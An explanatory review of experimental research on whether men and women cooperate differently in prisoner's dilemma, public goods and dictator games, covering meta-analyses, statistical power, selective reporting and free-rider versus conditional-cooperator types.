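# How participants' gender affects cooperation in social dilemma experiments

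## The games, and three ways a player's gender can matter

In a social dilemma, each person gains by not cooperating, but all are better off if everyone cooperates. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Swiss village of Törbel, where households share an alpine meadow. Each household profits from sending up another cow, but if every household does so, overgrazing ruins the meadow for all. Psychologists and economists study such conflicts with simple games for points or money, where they can set the payoffs and control what each player knows about the others. Since at least the 1960s, they have used these games to ask whether men and women cooperate at different rates. Their answers have often conflicted, partly because "does gender matter?" covers several questions that need different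 experiments.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher designed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Simpson and Van Vugt, in *Sex Differences in Cooperation*, use payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
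|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 3, partner 3 | You 1, partner 4 |
| **You defect** | You 4, partner 1 | You 2, partner 2 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. If both players cooperate, each gets R (reward, here 3), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment, 2). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation, 4) and the cooperator gets S (sucker, 1). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

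If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. Defecting earns one more point either way, so a player who wants only points doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists call defection the dominant choice. The partner faces the same table, so two players who both reason this way get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

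The payoffs vary between experiments. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, set T at 100 points, R at 70 and P at 30. Drouvelis, Gerson and colleagues (2023), in *Large losses from little lies*, used a looser version of the game from the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two players choose to split or steal a pot of £20. If both split, each gets £10. If only one steals, that player takes the whole £20, and if both steal, neither gets anything. P and S are both zero, so a player who expects the partner to steal loses nothing by splitting. Cooperation tends to be more common with such payoffs than in the strict game, so comparing raw cooperation rates between experiments requires care.

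### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group and lets people cooperate by degrees. In the version that Furtner, Kocher and colleagues (2021), in *Gender and cooperative preferences*, ran in Munich, four players start with 20 points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so every point in it returns 0.4 to each of the four. A player who contributes c points earns

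20 − c + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

| Who contributes | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One gives 20, three give nothing | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody gives anything | – | 20 | 80 |

A player gets back 0.4 for each point they contribute, so they lose 0.6 whatever the others do. A player who keeps all 20 points therefore always ends up with 12 more than if they had contributed them all. They get 44 instead of 32 when the other three contribute everything, and 20 instead of 8 when the others contribute nothing. The group gains 0.6 from each point contributed, so it does best when everyone contributes everything.

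### What standard theory predicts

Standard economic theory assumes that players understand the game and care only about their own earnings. If they play once, among strangers, all of them should defect in the prisoner's dilemma and contribute nothing to the pot in a public goods game. The payoffs don't depend on gender, so a man and a woman in the same position have the same best choice. Players who know nothing about their partner also cannot respond to the partner's gender.

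People cooperate far more than this theory predicts. In Bazazi and colleagues' experiment, participants cooperated in 52% of their games with partners they believed were human. This contradicts the theory's prediction that nobody cooperates, but its prediction that men and women behave alike could still be right. People who cooperate must have reasons that the payoffs don't include, such as a sense of fairness or a hope that their partner will cooperate too, and these reasons may or may not be equally common among men and women.

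### Own gender, partner's gender and the make-up of the group

Men and women may choose differently when they play the same game with the same information. Anonymous play is enough to study this effect of the player's own gender. Players may also treat a woman differently from a man, but only if they know their partner's gender. In *Gender-based pairings influence cooperative expectations and behaviours*, for instance, Cigarini, Vicens and Perelló (2020) had partners see each other before choosing. Finally, people may behave differently in all-male, all-female and mixed groups.

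Experimenters can easily mistake one of these effects for another. If men and women both cooperated 60% of the time with a partner they knew to be a woman, and 40% of the time with one they knew to be a man, a player's own gender would make no difference. But pairs of women would cooperate at 60% and pairs of men at 40%, so an experimenter who ran only same-sex pairs might conclude that women are more cooperative. Running mixed-sex pairs would reveal the mistake, because in them the men would cooperate at 60% and the women at 40%.

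In larger groups, the mix of men and women may also matter in ways that experiments with pairs can't show, for example when one woman plays with three men. Simpson and Van Vugt report the sociologist Jane Sell's argument that the mix should have an effect only when members know each other's gender. This seems right for a single anonymous decision. But over many rounds, even members of an anonymous group could raise or lower their contributions in response to one another's. If men and women responded differently, the mix would affect cooperation even if no one knew the others' gender.

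### What chance can assign

Researchers can test the effect of a partner's gender in a true experiment, because they decide what a player learns about the partner. Bazazi and colleagues paired each of 402 people in the UK with eight partners in random order. They presented four partners as humans and four as AI programs. Each set of four had one partner labelled male, one female, one non-binary and one as identifying with no gender. In fact, a computer chose every partner's moves at random. If the same participants cooperate more with partners under one label than another, the label caused the difference.

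With this control, participants may doubt that the humans are real, so the experimenters added waits of one to five seconds between games to make them more believable. Drouvelis and colleagues did not deceive anyone. In one treatment, they told players that the gender shown for their partner was drawn at random and might be false, which gave players less reason to act on it. In another they revealed the partner's true gender (224 players), and in another they withheld it (143 players). All the players could exchange messages for two minutes before choosing, so those who were told their partner's true gender also saw whatever that partner wrote.

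Experimenters can also randomly assign women to all-female or mixed groups, which lets them measure the causal effect of the group's make-up on women's behavior. Comparing all-female with all-male groups doesn't isolate this effect, because it also compares women with men.

Experimenters cannot assign a player's own gender. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, discuss this obstacle for race and sex, and recommend studying how people respond to the trait they perceive in someone else. That approach can test the effect of a partner's perceived gender, but not the effect of the player's own. Capraro (2018) pooled the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that a single research group had run online since 2013, with 7,322 participants in the United States, and found women about four percentage points more cooperative than men. This is an observed difference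 between groups that also differ in upbringing, field of study and how they came to take part.

Recruitment alone can produce a gap of nearly that size. Drouvelis and colleagues ran their game in two university laboratories, where about 51% of the participants were men, and on an online platform, where 35% were. Players stole in 43% of cases in the British laboratory, 36% in the Singaporean one and 18% online. Even if men and women had stolen at the same rate within each location, women in the pooled data would still have stolen almost three percentage points less often than men, because a larger share of them played online. The researchers allowed for location in their analysis, and Capraro's participants all came through one platform, but studies that pool different sources without such a correction are open to this error.

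Field of study is harder to deal with. Some evidence suggests that training in economics makes people less cooperative in well-known games, and Furtner and colleagues recruited students of every subject except economics. But if gender influences who chooses economics, excluding economics students or adjusting for field of study statistically may remove part of the gender difference the researchers set out to measure. Greiner and Rubin call this posttreatment bias. How much it matters depends on the purpose, because the unadjusted difference is enough to predict how a mixed group of students will play but is only a start towards explaining why the difference exists.

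Most experimenters measure gender coarsely, asking participants to report it in a questionnaire and then comparing two categories. Every study of gender in the review by Pedrazzini and colleagues treated it as binary. Bazazi and colleagues used four gender labels for partners, but had too few participants outside the two usual categories to analyse them separately. Some authors write "sex" and others write "gender", but both words usually refer to the same questionnaire answer.

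### Preferences, beliefs and repetition

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons. One player may defect because she expects her partner to cooperate and wants the higher payoff, while another would gladly cooperate but expects her partner to defect. They differ in their preferences (what they would like to do given the others' behaviour) and in their beliefs (how they expect the others to behave). In the prisoner's dilemma, beliefs are irrelevant to a player who cares only about points, because defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. Beliefs matter when a player is willing to cooperate with a partner who also cooperates.

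To tell the two apart, experimenters record beliefs separately. Bazazi and colleagues asked participants to predict their partner's move alongside each choice. When participants defected against a supposed human, they had predicted defection 70.5% of the time and cooperation 29.5% of the time. Those who predicted cooperation and defected anyway were exploiting their partner. The motives of the rest are less clear, because a selfish player and a discouraged cooperator would both predict defection and defect. Furtner and colleagues asked players to guess the others' average contribution and awarded 9 points for a correct guess, 6 if it was off by one and 3 if it was off by two. They also had each player fill in a contribution schedule, stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, so that players didn't have to guess.

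Players who expect their partner to cooperate usually cooperate more themselves. In *Sex Affects the Relationship Between Third Party Punishment and Cooperation*, 67% of women and 62% of men cooperated, while 68% of women and 65% of men expected their partner to. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both women and men were much more likely to cooperate if they expected their partner to. It is unclear whether people cooperate because they expect others to, or assume that others will act as they do.

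All of this concerns one-shot play, in which partners meet only once. In repeated play, the same people meet over several rounds, and a selfish player may have reason to cooperate now so that the partner cooperates later. Choices then reflect both goodwill and strategy, and after the first round they also depend on what the partner has done. A participant who plays ten games against ten different partners, as in Bazazi and colleagues' experiment, is still playing one-shot games.

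### How large a difference is

Researchers often express a gap between men and women as an effect size d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. One example comes from the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. (The game tests generosity and is not a social dilemma.) In *Are women more generous than men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021) found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men, with a d of 0.16. The standard deviation was therefore about 25 points, roughly six times the gap. If giving followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would give more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

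The same percentage-point gap can give a different d in another game. When players can only cooperate or defect, and about half cooperate, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a 4-point gap gives a d of only 0.08.

Single experiments rarely have enough participants to detect differences this small. An experiment needs around 600 women and 600 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.16 at the usual 5% significance threshold. The Munich experiment, with 89 women and 55 men, had about a 15% chance. Many small studies will therefore miss a real difference of this size, and others will report a difference that does not exist. Simpson and Van Vugt point out that, with thousands of prisoner's dilemma experiments on record, chance alone should produce some of these false findings.

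A meta-analysis addresses this by putting the results of many studies of the same question on a common scale, such as d, and averaging them, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. Bilén and colleagues went further and gathered the original data of 53 studies, with 15,016 individual observations. Pooling this much data reduces the role of chance, but it does not establish that an observed difference is causal. An average near zero can also hide real differences that go in opposite directions under different conditions, so analysts also compare subsets of studies, such as those with same-sex groups and those with mixed-sex groups. These comparisons are particularly important for cooperation, because the two meta-analyses that Pedrazzini and colleagues cite found no significant overall difference between men and women.

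## Do men and women cooperate at different rates on average?

Early experiments gave conflicting results. Brown-Kruse and Hummels (1993) had students play a public goods game in all-male and all-female groups, and the men contributed more. Cadsby and Maynes (1998) also compared all-male with all-female groups and did not replicate the result. However, they had changed the game so that a group received the public good only if its contributions reached a threshold. This isn't a pure social dilemma, because a selfish player can profit from contributing when the group would otherwise fall just short. It is hard to tell whether the earlier finding was a fluke or the new rule removed the difference. Nowell and Tinkler (1994) ran a public goods game with all-male, all-female and mixed groups, and the all-female groups contributed most. Seguino, Stevens and Lutz (1996) also found that women contributed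 more than men.

Prisoner's dilemma experiments also produced conflicting results. Rapoport and Chammah (1965) had pairs of students play each other hundreds of times, and men cooperated more than women. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), who were studying whether learning economics makes people less cooperative, had students meet in person before choosing in private. Drouvelis and colleagues note that the women in that experiment cooperated at a substantially higher rate than the men.

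*Sex differences in cooperativeness*, a study of Buryats in southern Siberia, reports that among earlier studies of same-sex groups, four found women more cooperative, one found men more cooperative and five found no significant difference. These results could all be correct if men and women respond differently to features such as repetition or conversation. But most experiments of this kind had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants, which may be too few, so the results could also be mostly noise. Pooling the studies helps to distinguish between these explanations.

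### The two meta-analyses

Balliet and colleagues (2011), in *Sex differences in cooperation: A meta-analytic review of social dilemmas*, gathered 272 effect sizes from 50 years of research. These covered 31,642 participants in 18 countries, with most of the studies coming from the United States, the Netherlands, England and Japan, according to UPI's *Study: Men as cooperative as women* (2011). The average effect size d was −0.05, which did not differ significantly from zero. Negative values mean that women cooperated more, so the average leans very slightly towards women, by 2.5 percentage points in a game where about half the players cooperate. Women were more cooperative than men in mixed-sex interactions (d = −0.22), but pairs of men were more cooperative than pairs of women (d = 0.16). The Buryat study, by contrast, summarises the literature as showing that men are marginally more cooperative.

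The average difference was not significant, although a d of 0.05 would have been more than four standard errors from zero in a single experiment with all 31,642 participants, half of them women. The most likely reason is that the 272 results varied much more than chance would produce, which makes their average less certain. For example, men cooperated more than women in repeated games. The average therefore depends on which experiments researchers ran, and more repeated games would have shifted it towards men even if people behaved the same way.

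Spadaro, Jin and Balliet (2022), in *Gender differences in cooperation across 20 societies*, combined 126 comparisons of men and women within the same study. They found an average difference of d = 0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.038 to 0.060. The interval excludes an average gap larger than 0.06 in either direction, or 3 percentage points when half the players cooperate. *New perspectives on the evolution of women's cooperation* (Fox, Scelza and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the journal issue containing this paper, contrasts it with an earlier, less diverse meta-analysis, but the two meta-analyses agree on the overall average. Their agreement is not fully independent evidence, since Balliet worked on both and they probably share many experiments.

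Spadaro and colleagues also compared 972 estimates of average cooperation across studies and found slightly more cooperation in mostly female samples. This is weaker evidence than the 126 comparisons within studies, because men and women in the same study play the same game for the same stakes, whereas a mostly female sample may differ from a mostly male one in country, field of study, payoffs and much else.

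Comparing laboratories that recruit different shares of women can suggest a gender difference where none exists. In a made-up example, economics laboratories recruit 40% women and have 45% cooperation, psychology laboratories recruit 75% women and have 52% cooperation, and men and women within each laboratory cooperate at the same rate. A researcher who compared the laboratories would find that the share of women was 35 points higher in psychology and cooperation 7 points higher. Dividing 7 by 0.35, the researcher would wrongly infer that women cooperate 20 points more often than men.

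Researchers can adjust statistically for differences in study design, but national comparisons suggest that this often isn't enough. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), Andre, Boneva and colleagues offered the same two-option choice to people in 125 countries. Their national cooperation rates were positively correlated with those from a prisoner's dilemma that another team had run identically in 42 countries. Neither set of rates was correlated with an index that Spadaro and colleagues had built from more than 1,500 differently designed studies, even though the index adjusted for design. If adjustment cannot recover differences between countries, it may not recover a much smaller difference between men and women.

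### A four-point gap in anonymous one-shot games

*Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 31 similar studies from one research group. In each study, paired anonymous Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each received between 10 and 50 cents and could transfer some or all of it to the other. The experimenters multiplied any transfer by a number between 1.1 and 10, depending on the study. They excluded anyone who failed any of four questions about the game, to make sure the remaining players understood that they would earn more by keeping their money.

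The group had recorded 10,951 choices, but some people had taken part more than once, so Capraro kept only each person's first choice, which left 7,322. Women transferred 49.7% of their money on average and men 45.2%. This 4.5-point gap was highly significant and shrank only slightly, to 3.9 points, after adjusting for age and education. When Capraro instead estimated the gap within each of the 31 studies and averaged the results, it was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 5.7. These estimates correspond to a d somewhat below 0.1.

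Rand found almost the same gap in *Social dilemma cooperation (unlike Dictator Game giving) is intuitive for men…* (2017). Women spent 3.7 percentage points more of their money on cooperation than men did (interval 2.2 to 5.2). This analysis also used 31 studies, with 13,447 participants in anonymous one-shot games. The games included prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and the second move in trust games, where a player decides how much to return to someone who has sent them money. Some of the data came from Capraro, so the second result only partly confirms the first.

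These estimates conflict only mildly with those from the meta-analyses. If women truly cooperated more by about d = 0.035, or less than two percentage points, that would fit both Spadaro's interval and the one Capraro obtained by averaging the 31 studies. But there is little reason to expect the gap to be the same in every setting. Capraro and Rand studied strangers who met once, anonymously, while the meta-analyses also cover repeated games and games in which players could see one another. If women cooperate slightly more in one setting, that gap can disappear from an average that includes settings where men cooperate more.

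In *A cross‐national analysis of sex differences in prisoner's dilemma games*, Dorrough and Glöckner (2019) found that women cooperated significantly less than men. This result is harder to reconcile with Capraro's because the study also used one-shot games with anonymous partners and real payments. Its 2,429 participants came from 12 countries, and each national sample matched the adult population in age and sex. The researchers attribute the difference to women's lower expectations of cooperation from their partners.

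The two projects differed in who took part. Capraro's participants were Americans who did online tasks for money and had passed a comprehension test. If the test excluded different sorts of men and women, it could have created or hidden part of the gap. Capraro also notes that cooperation cost at most 50 cents, and that the result might not hold for larger stakes or in other societies. His results are best read as showing that women cooperated about four points more than men in one large and fairly uniform set of experiments. Dorrough and Glöckner's result is a good reason not to extend that figure to anonymous one-shot games everywhere.

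### What small experiments could have shown

Many laboratory studies are about as large as an experiment in which 50 women and 50 men each choose once whether to cooperate. If the true cooperation rate is near 50%, the observed gap between men and women in such an experiment has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it has to reach almost 20 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true gap is 4 points, an experiment of this size will nearly always fail to find a significant difference.

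To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, researchers need a sample large enough for the true gap to equal 2.8 standard errors. (The figure is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) In terms of d, the number of people needed of each gender is

n = 2 × 2.8² / d².

Researchers need about 2,450 women and 2,450 men to detect a gap of 4 percentage points around a 50% cooperation rate (d = 0.08). To detect Balliet's average of d = 0.05, they need about 6,300 of each, which is more than Capraro had. The table gives figures for other sample sizes, assuming each person makes one choice.

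| Women and men, each | Smallest gap that is significant | Gap detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 28 points | 7% |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points | 9% |
| 500 | 6 points | 9 points | 24% |
| 2,450 | 3 points | 4 points | 80% |
| 6,300 | 2 points | 2.5 points | 99% |

Small experiments could therefore have found a very large gender difference. If women's cooperation rate were 30 points higher than men's in most settings, researchers would have noticed quickly and agreed about it. Their disagreement is evidence against a gap of that size. But no laboratory study with a hundred participants could have established or ruled out a four-point gap. For instance, *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) reports no gender difference among the 107 people who completed the experiment,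 but a gap as large as Capraro's could easily have gone undetected.

When a small experiment does find a significant gender gap, it will overstate the gap's size. With 50 people of each gender and a true gap of 4 points, a significant estimate must be about five times too large, and roughly one in eight significant estimates will also point in the wrong direction. A mix of mostly null results, with some significant findings for women and some for men, is therefore what a small, constant difference would produce across many small experiments.

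Having each person make several choices averages out some of the noise in individual behaviour. In a repeated public goods game, however, members of a group respond to one another, so their contributions are not independent. For example, one generous player may encourage the other three to contribute. Ten groups of four therefore provide closer to ten independent observations than to forty, and an analyst who treats them as forty will find too many significant differences.

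### Selective reporting

Five of the ten same-sex studies reported a significant difference, which low power alone cannot explain. If each study had about a 7% chance of a significant result, researchers would have had to run around seventy studies to obtain five. Larger samples would reduce that number, but some further explanation seems necessary. Real differences in particular settings may have been much larger than four points, analysts may have treated members of the same group as independent, or researchers may have run many more comparisons than they published.

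Selective reporting is a particular danger here because gender is easy to record, and almost every experimenter asks participants for it at the end, whatever the experiment is about. Someone who finds a striking difference can write about it, and someone who finds none may leave gender out of the paper. Since a difference in either direction is interesting, this selection need not push the average towards men or women. It could instead fill the literature with exaggerated differences in both directions, and a meta-analyst who averaged them might still get an average difference near zero.

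The best protection against publication bias is to use all the data from studies done for another purpose. Rand's sources come close to this. They were studies of whether people cooperate more when they decide intuitively, and none of the original papers had analysed gender, so the gender result could not have influenced which ones were published. Capraro likewise included every relevant study by the research group, whether or not it showed a difference. These choices make the four-point gap more credible than a gap of the same size drawn from published gender comparisons, but they don't make the participants more representative.

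### Generosity when there is nothing to gain

The pooled evidence on gender is more consistent for giving in the dictator game than for cooperation. In this game, one player gives money to another, without the prospect of mutual gain that makes cooperation worthwhile. *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (2022), a meta-analysis of 136 experimental conditions, found that women were more generous than men, as Bilén and colleagues had found.

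Bilén and colleagues' average gap of 4 percentage points combines giving to another participant with giving to a charity. Women gave 2.3 points more than men to another participant (d = 0.10) and 10.9 points more to a charity (d = 0.35), although the charity gap fell to 8 points without one study in which people had to give all or nothing. Small samples were a problem here too, as the median paper on giving to another person had 130 participants and a 9% chance of detecting the 2.3-point difference. However, the researchers had asked for original data even from studies that never reported a gender result, and they found no sign of publication bias in statistical tests. Papers with gender in the title did not show a larger gap than the others.

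*Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 675 women and 486 men at a Spanish university each decided how much of €10 to give to an anonymous partner. The researchers had planned for at least 484 of each, enough for 80% power to detect a four-point gap in the direction they predicted. Women gave 35% on average and men 25%. About 92% of the women gave something, compared with 75% of the men. After adjustment for age, reasoning ability, personality, emotions and several other factors, the gap was 7.5 points.

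The unadjusted gap corresponds to a d of about 0.45, more than four times Bilén and colleagues' figure for giving to another participant. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a ten-point difference in this sample. But the result comes from one university, and the researchers registered their plan only after collecting 749 of the 1,161 observations, so it offered less protection than a plan made in advance. Bilén and colleagues also found that the true gap varies between experiments. The ten-point difference is strong evidence that women are more generous in some populations, but the pooled estimate is a better guide to the typical size of the gap.

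In anonymous one-shot games, women lead men by about the same amount in generosity and cooperation. The gap is d = 0.10 for giving to another participant and slightly less for cooperation in Capraro's and Rand's data. The two gaps differ mainly when experimenters change the setting. Women's lead in giving grows when the recipient is a charity, while their lead in cooperation disappears in the broad meta-analyses and reverses in Dorrough and Glöckner's 12 countries.

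One reason is that cooperation, unlike generosity, depends on what people expect their partner to do. A generous person can simply give in the dictator game, but may hold back in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect their partner to defect. If women care slightly more about the other player but expect slightly less cooperation, they could cooperate more than men, less than men or equally often, depending on which effect is larger. Dorrough and Glöckner's finding that lower expectations account for women's lower cooperation fits this explanation. So does the pattern described in *Does she compensate the victim while he punishes the perpetrator* (2020), where women tend to give more when altruism is the only motive and men tend to transfer more when doing so involves risk.

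Rand offers another explanation, based on which behaviours benefit people in daily life. Cooperating with someone today can make them cooperate tomorrow, so both men and women learn that cooperation is usually worthwhile. Repeated dictator giving doesn't bring the same benefit, because two people who hand the same ten euros back and forth are no richer. Giving benefits the giver only if it improves their reputation. Rand argues that it improves women's reputations more than men's, because others expect women to be unselfish and criticise them when they aren't. This argument draws on social role theory, the view that men and women behave differently because their societies give them different roles and expectations.

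If people act on such habits when they decide quickly, encouraging intuitive decisions should raise cooperation among both men and women but raise giving in dictator games only among women. In the studies that Rand pooled, experimenters encouraged intuition by imposing time pressure, giving participants a distracting task or asking them to trust their instincts. Cooperation rose by 9.0 percentage points among women and 6.2 among men, a difference that was not significant. In 22 dictator game studies, encouraging intuition increased giving among women but had no significant effect among men.

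The pattern matches Rand's prediction, but the main analysis excluded people who ignored the instructions, for example by answering too slowly under time pressure. Those who remained may differ from those excluded, so the comparison is no longer fully random. When everyone was included, the increases in cooperation fell to 7.1 points for women and 5.0 for men. In a large multi-laboratory replication, time pressure increased cooperation only when the analysts excluded people who had not complied.

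## Free-riders and conditional cooperators among men and women

Men and women can contribute about the same amount on average and still behave differently. If every woman in an experiment puts 10 of her 20 points into the shared pot, while half the men put in all 20 and half put in nothing, both genders average 10. The mix of contributions also affects how a group fares over time, since people who see others giving nothing often cut their own contributions.

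Experimenters cannot tell from a single contribution whether a player is selfish or a discouraged cooperator, so they ask players what they would do in every situation that could arise.

### How experimenters sort players into types

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced the standard method in 2001. Furtner and colleagues used it in their Munich experiment and, like some earlier researchers, added a question about beliefs. Each player first made an unconditional contribution, deciding how many of 20 points to put into the pot without knowing what the other three would do. Each player then filled in a contribution schedule with 21 boxes, one for every possible average contribution by the others from 0 to 20. Finally, each player guessed what the others had contributed on average. Players learned no results until the session ended.

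The experimenters gave each player's schedule a one-in-four chance of counting, so that players couldn't appear generous without risking any money. After everyone had finished, a participant rolled a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed the amount listed in their schedule, while the other three contributed the amounts they had chosen at the start.

In an example from the players' instructions, the other three members contribute 0, 2 and 5 points, an average of 2.33, which rounds to 2. If the selected player wrote 1 in the box for an average of 2, the pot holds 8 points, each member gets 3.2 from it, and the selected player ends up with 22.2. If the player wrote 19, the pot holds 26 points, each member gets 10.4, and the player ends up with 11.4. Writing 19 instead of 1 therefore leaves the player with 10.8 fewer points and each of the others with 7.2 more.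 Someone who cares only about money should write 0 in every box.

Players did not know about the paid guess until after they had contributed. If they had known, they might have contributed differently, or guessed low as insurance, to win the bonus if the others gave little and the pot paid badly. Asking last also has a drawback, because a player who has just given nothing may justify it by reporting that they expected little from the others.

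The researchers then sorted the schedules into four types. A free-rider wrote 0 in all 21 boxes. A conditional cooperator gave more as the others gave more, either without any dips or with a positive rank correlation significant at the 1% level (about 0.55 or higher with 21 boxes). A hump-shaped contributor gave more up to some point and less beyond it. Everyone else went under "other". The scheme has no type for someone who gives everything whatever the others do.

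These labels are rough. One conditional cooperator may match the others' contributions exactly, while another gives 5 points when the others give 20. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) counted only a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators. The same person may also change type when the payoffs change.

Some people may fill in a rising schedule because they misunderstand the game. Experimenters have found much the same mix of types when the other players were computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. Furtner and colleagues started the game only after every player had correctly calculated the earnings in a set of exercises, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

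### Fewer free-riders among the women in Munich

The Munich women contributed 7.60 points on average and the men 5.38. This gap of 11 percentage points was statistically significant, but it is nearly three times the gap in Capraro's much larger data set. Significant differences found in experiments with as few as 144 people tend to be larger than the true effect. Women also expected the others to contribute more than men did (7.73 points versus 6.45), a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06).

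The schedules revealed a large difference in types. Almost a third of the men were free-riders, compared with about a ninth of the women.

| Type | Men | Women | Men gave | Women gave | Men expected | Women expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 17 (30.9%) | 10 (11.2%) | 1.41 | 0.50 | 3.88 | 4.80 |
| Conditional cooperator | 25 (45.5%) | 55 (61.8%) | 8.12 | 8.14 | 8.00 | 7.82 |
| Hump-shaped | 10 (18.2%) | 6 (6.7%) | 4.90 | 8.83 | 6.80 | 9.17 |
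| Other | 3 (5.5%) | 18 (20.2%) | 6.67 | 9.44 | 7.00 | 8.61 |
| All | 55 | 89 | 5.38 | 7.60 | 6.45 | 7.73 |

The amounts in the table are unconditional contributions and guesses, in points. Male and female conditional cooperators contributed almost exactly the same amount and expected almost the same from others. In their schedules, an extra point from the others raised their own contribution by about the same amount, with no significant gender difference. Free-riders contributed a little in their first decision, although their schedules were all zeros, so the types predict behaviour well but not perfectly.

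To see how much of the gap comes from the mix of types, imagine that the men had the women's mix but that men of each type still gave what they actually gave. Their average would be

0.112 × 1.41 + 0.618 × 8.12 + 0.067 × 4.90 + 0.202 × 6.67 ≈ 6.85.

That is 1.47 points more than the men's actual average, or about two thirds of the 2.22-point gap. The remaining third comes from the hump-shaped and "other" players, among whom women gave more than men. If the women instead had the men's mix of types but kept their own contributions within each type, their average would fall to about 5.98, and the mix would account for 73% of the gap.

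These figures depend heavily on the only three men in the "other" type, who make up 5.5% of the real men but represent 20.2% of the hypothetical ones. If one of them had given five points more, the mix of types would account for about 80% of the gap, and if he had given five points less, for just over half. Merging the hump-shaped and "other" types, which avoids relying on three people, also gives a little over half. The mix probably explains a good part of the Munich gap, but its share can't be determined precisely from this experiment.

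The calculation also doesn't separate types from beliefs. Free-riders expected much smaller contributions from others than conditional cooperators did, so lowering the share of free-riders among men also raises men's average expectation. Furtner and colleagues addressed this with a regression that corrects for players who would have contributed less than 0 or more than 20 points if they could. Among players with the same beliefs, women gave an estimated 1.57 points more than men. When the researchers added types to the regression, the difference fell to 1.34 points and was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that they had explained the gap.

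That conclusion is too strong. The estimate barely fell, and it was already only marginally significant before that (p = 0.10). Its standard error was 0.92 points, so the result is consistent with a true difference of zero or of 3 points. In a sample of this size, the loss of significance is weak evidence that nothing remains to be explained.

### Six more countries

Members of the same team had already run very similar experiments in Austria, Colombia, Ethiopia, Japan, the United States and Vietnam. They ran them for reasons unrelated to gender, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. These experiments had 449 participants, 282 men and 167 women. 21% of the men and 8% of the women were free-riders, while 52% of the men and 61% of the women were conditional cooperators.

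Furtner and colleagues describe both differences as robust, but the difference in free-riding has much better support. The shares of free-riders and women both varied by country, so comparing men and women within each country is safer than comparing the pooled totals. Averaging the within-country gaps, weighted by each country's numbers of men and women, gives a free-riding gap of about 10 percentage points, still well beyond what chance would usually produce. The gap in conditional cooperation shrinks from 9 points to between 5 and 6, which could easily be chance.

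The samples from individual countries are too small to support many conclusions. Men free-rode more often in Austria, Colombia, Ethiopia and the United States. In Vietnam there was one free-rider of each gender. In Japan women free-rode more often, but only six women took part, because the experiment was held at a technical university. Colombia supplied almost half of all participants.

Average contributions varied more than the types did. Across the six countries, women gave an average of 7.08 points out of 20 and men 6.63, a difference that was not significant. In one Colombian study of 94 people, women gave slightly less than men (7.42 against 8.00), although 4% of the women were free-riders, compared with 19% of the men. The men expected larger contributions from others than the women did.

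Furtner and colleagues think earlier experiments disagreed because, although men are more often free-riders almost everywhere, men's and women's expectations of others' cooperation vary between experiments. On their account, women give clearly more than men where women are more optimistic, as in Munich, and the gap closes or reverses where men are more optimistic. Dorrough and Glöckner's 12-country prisoner's dilemma fits this account, since women expected less cooperation than men did and cooperated less.

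However, none of these experiments manipulated players' beliefs, so the explanation rests on correlations. Furtner and colleagues also suggest that women's beliefs respond more to small situational cues, which would make their contributions more changeable, but they acknowledge that they did not test this. If they are right, a leader's good example should influence women more than men. In Honduras, however, men responded more than women to their peers.

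### More men at both extremes

Men were more likely than women to contribute everything as well as nothing. Across Munich and the six other countries, 30.3% of men and 15.3% of women made an unconditional contribution of zero, while 6% of men and 3% of women gave everything. Furtner and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Andreoni and Vesterlund (2001) that varied the cost of giving money to someone else. Men in that experiment were more likely to be perfectly selfish or perfectly selfless, and women were more often in between.

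Thöni, Volk and Cortina looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in *Greater Male Variability in Cooperation* (2021), using the original data of 40 samples from 23 social dilemma studies, with 8,123 participants. Men and women cooperated equally on average, but men were much more likely to behave selfishly or altruistically, and women were much more likely to cooperate moderately. According to Science Times (2020), the men were more often free-riders or unconditional helpers, who give even when others don't, and the women were more often conditional cooperators.

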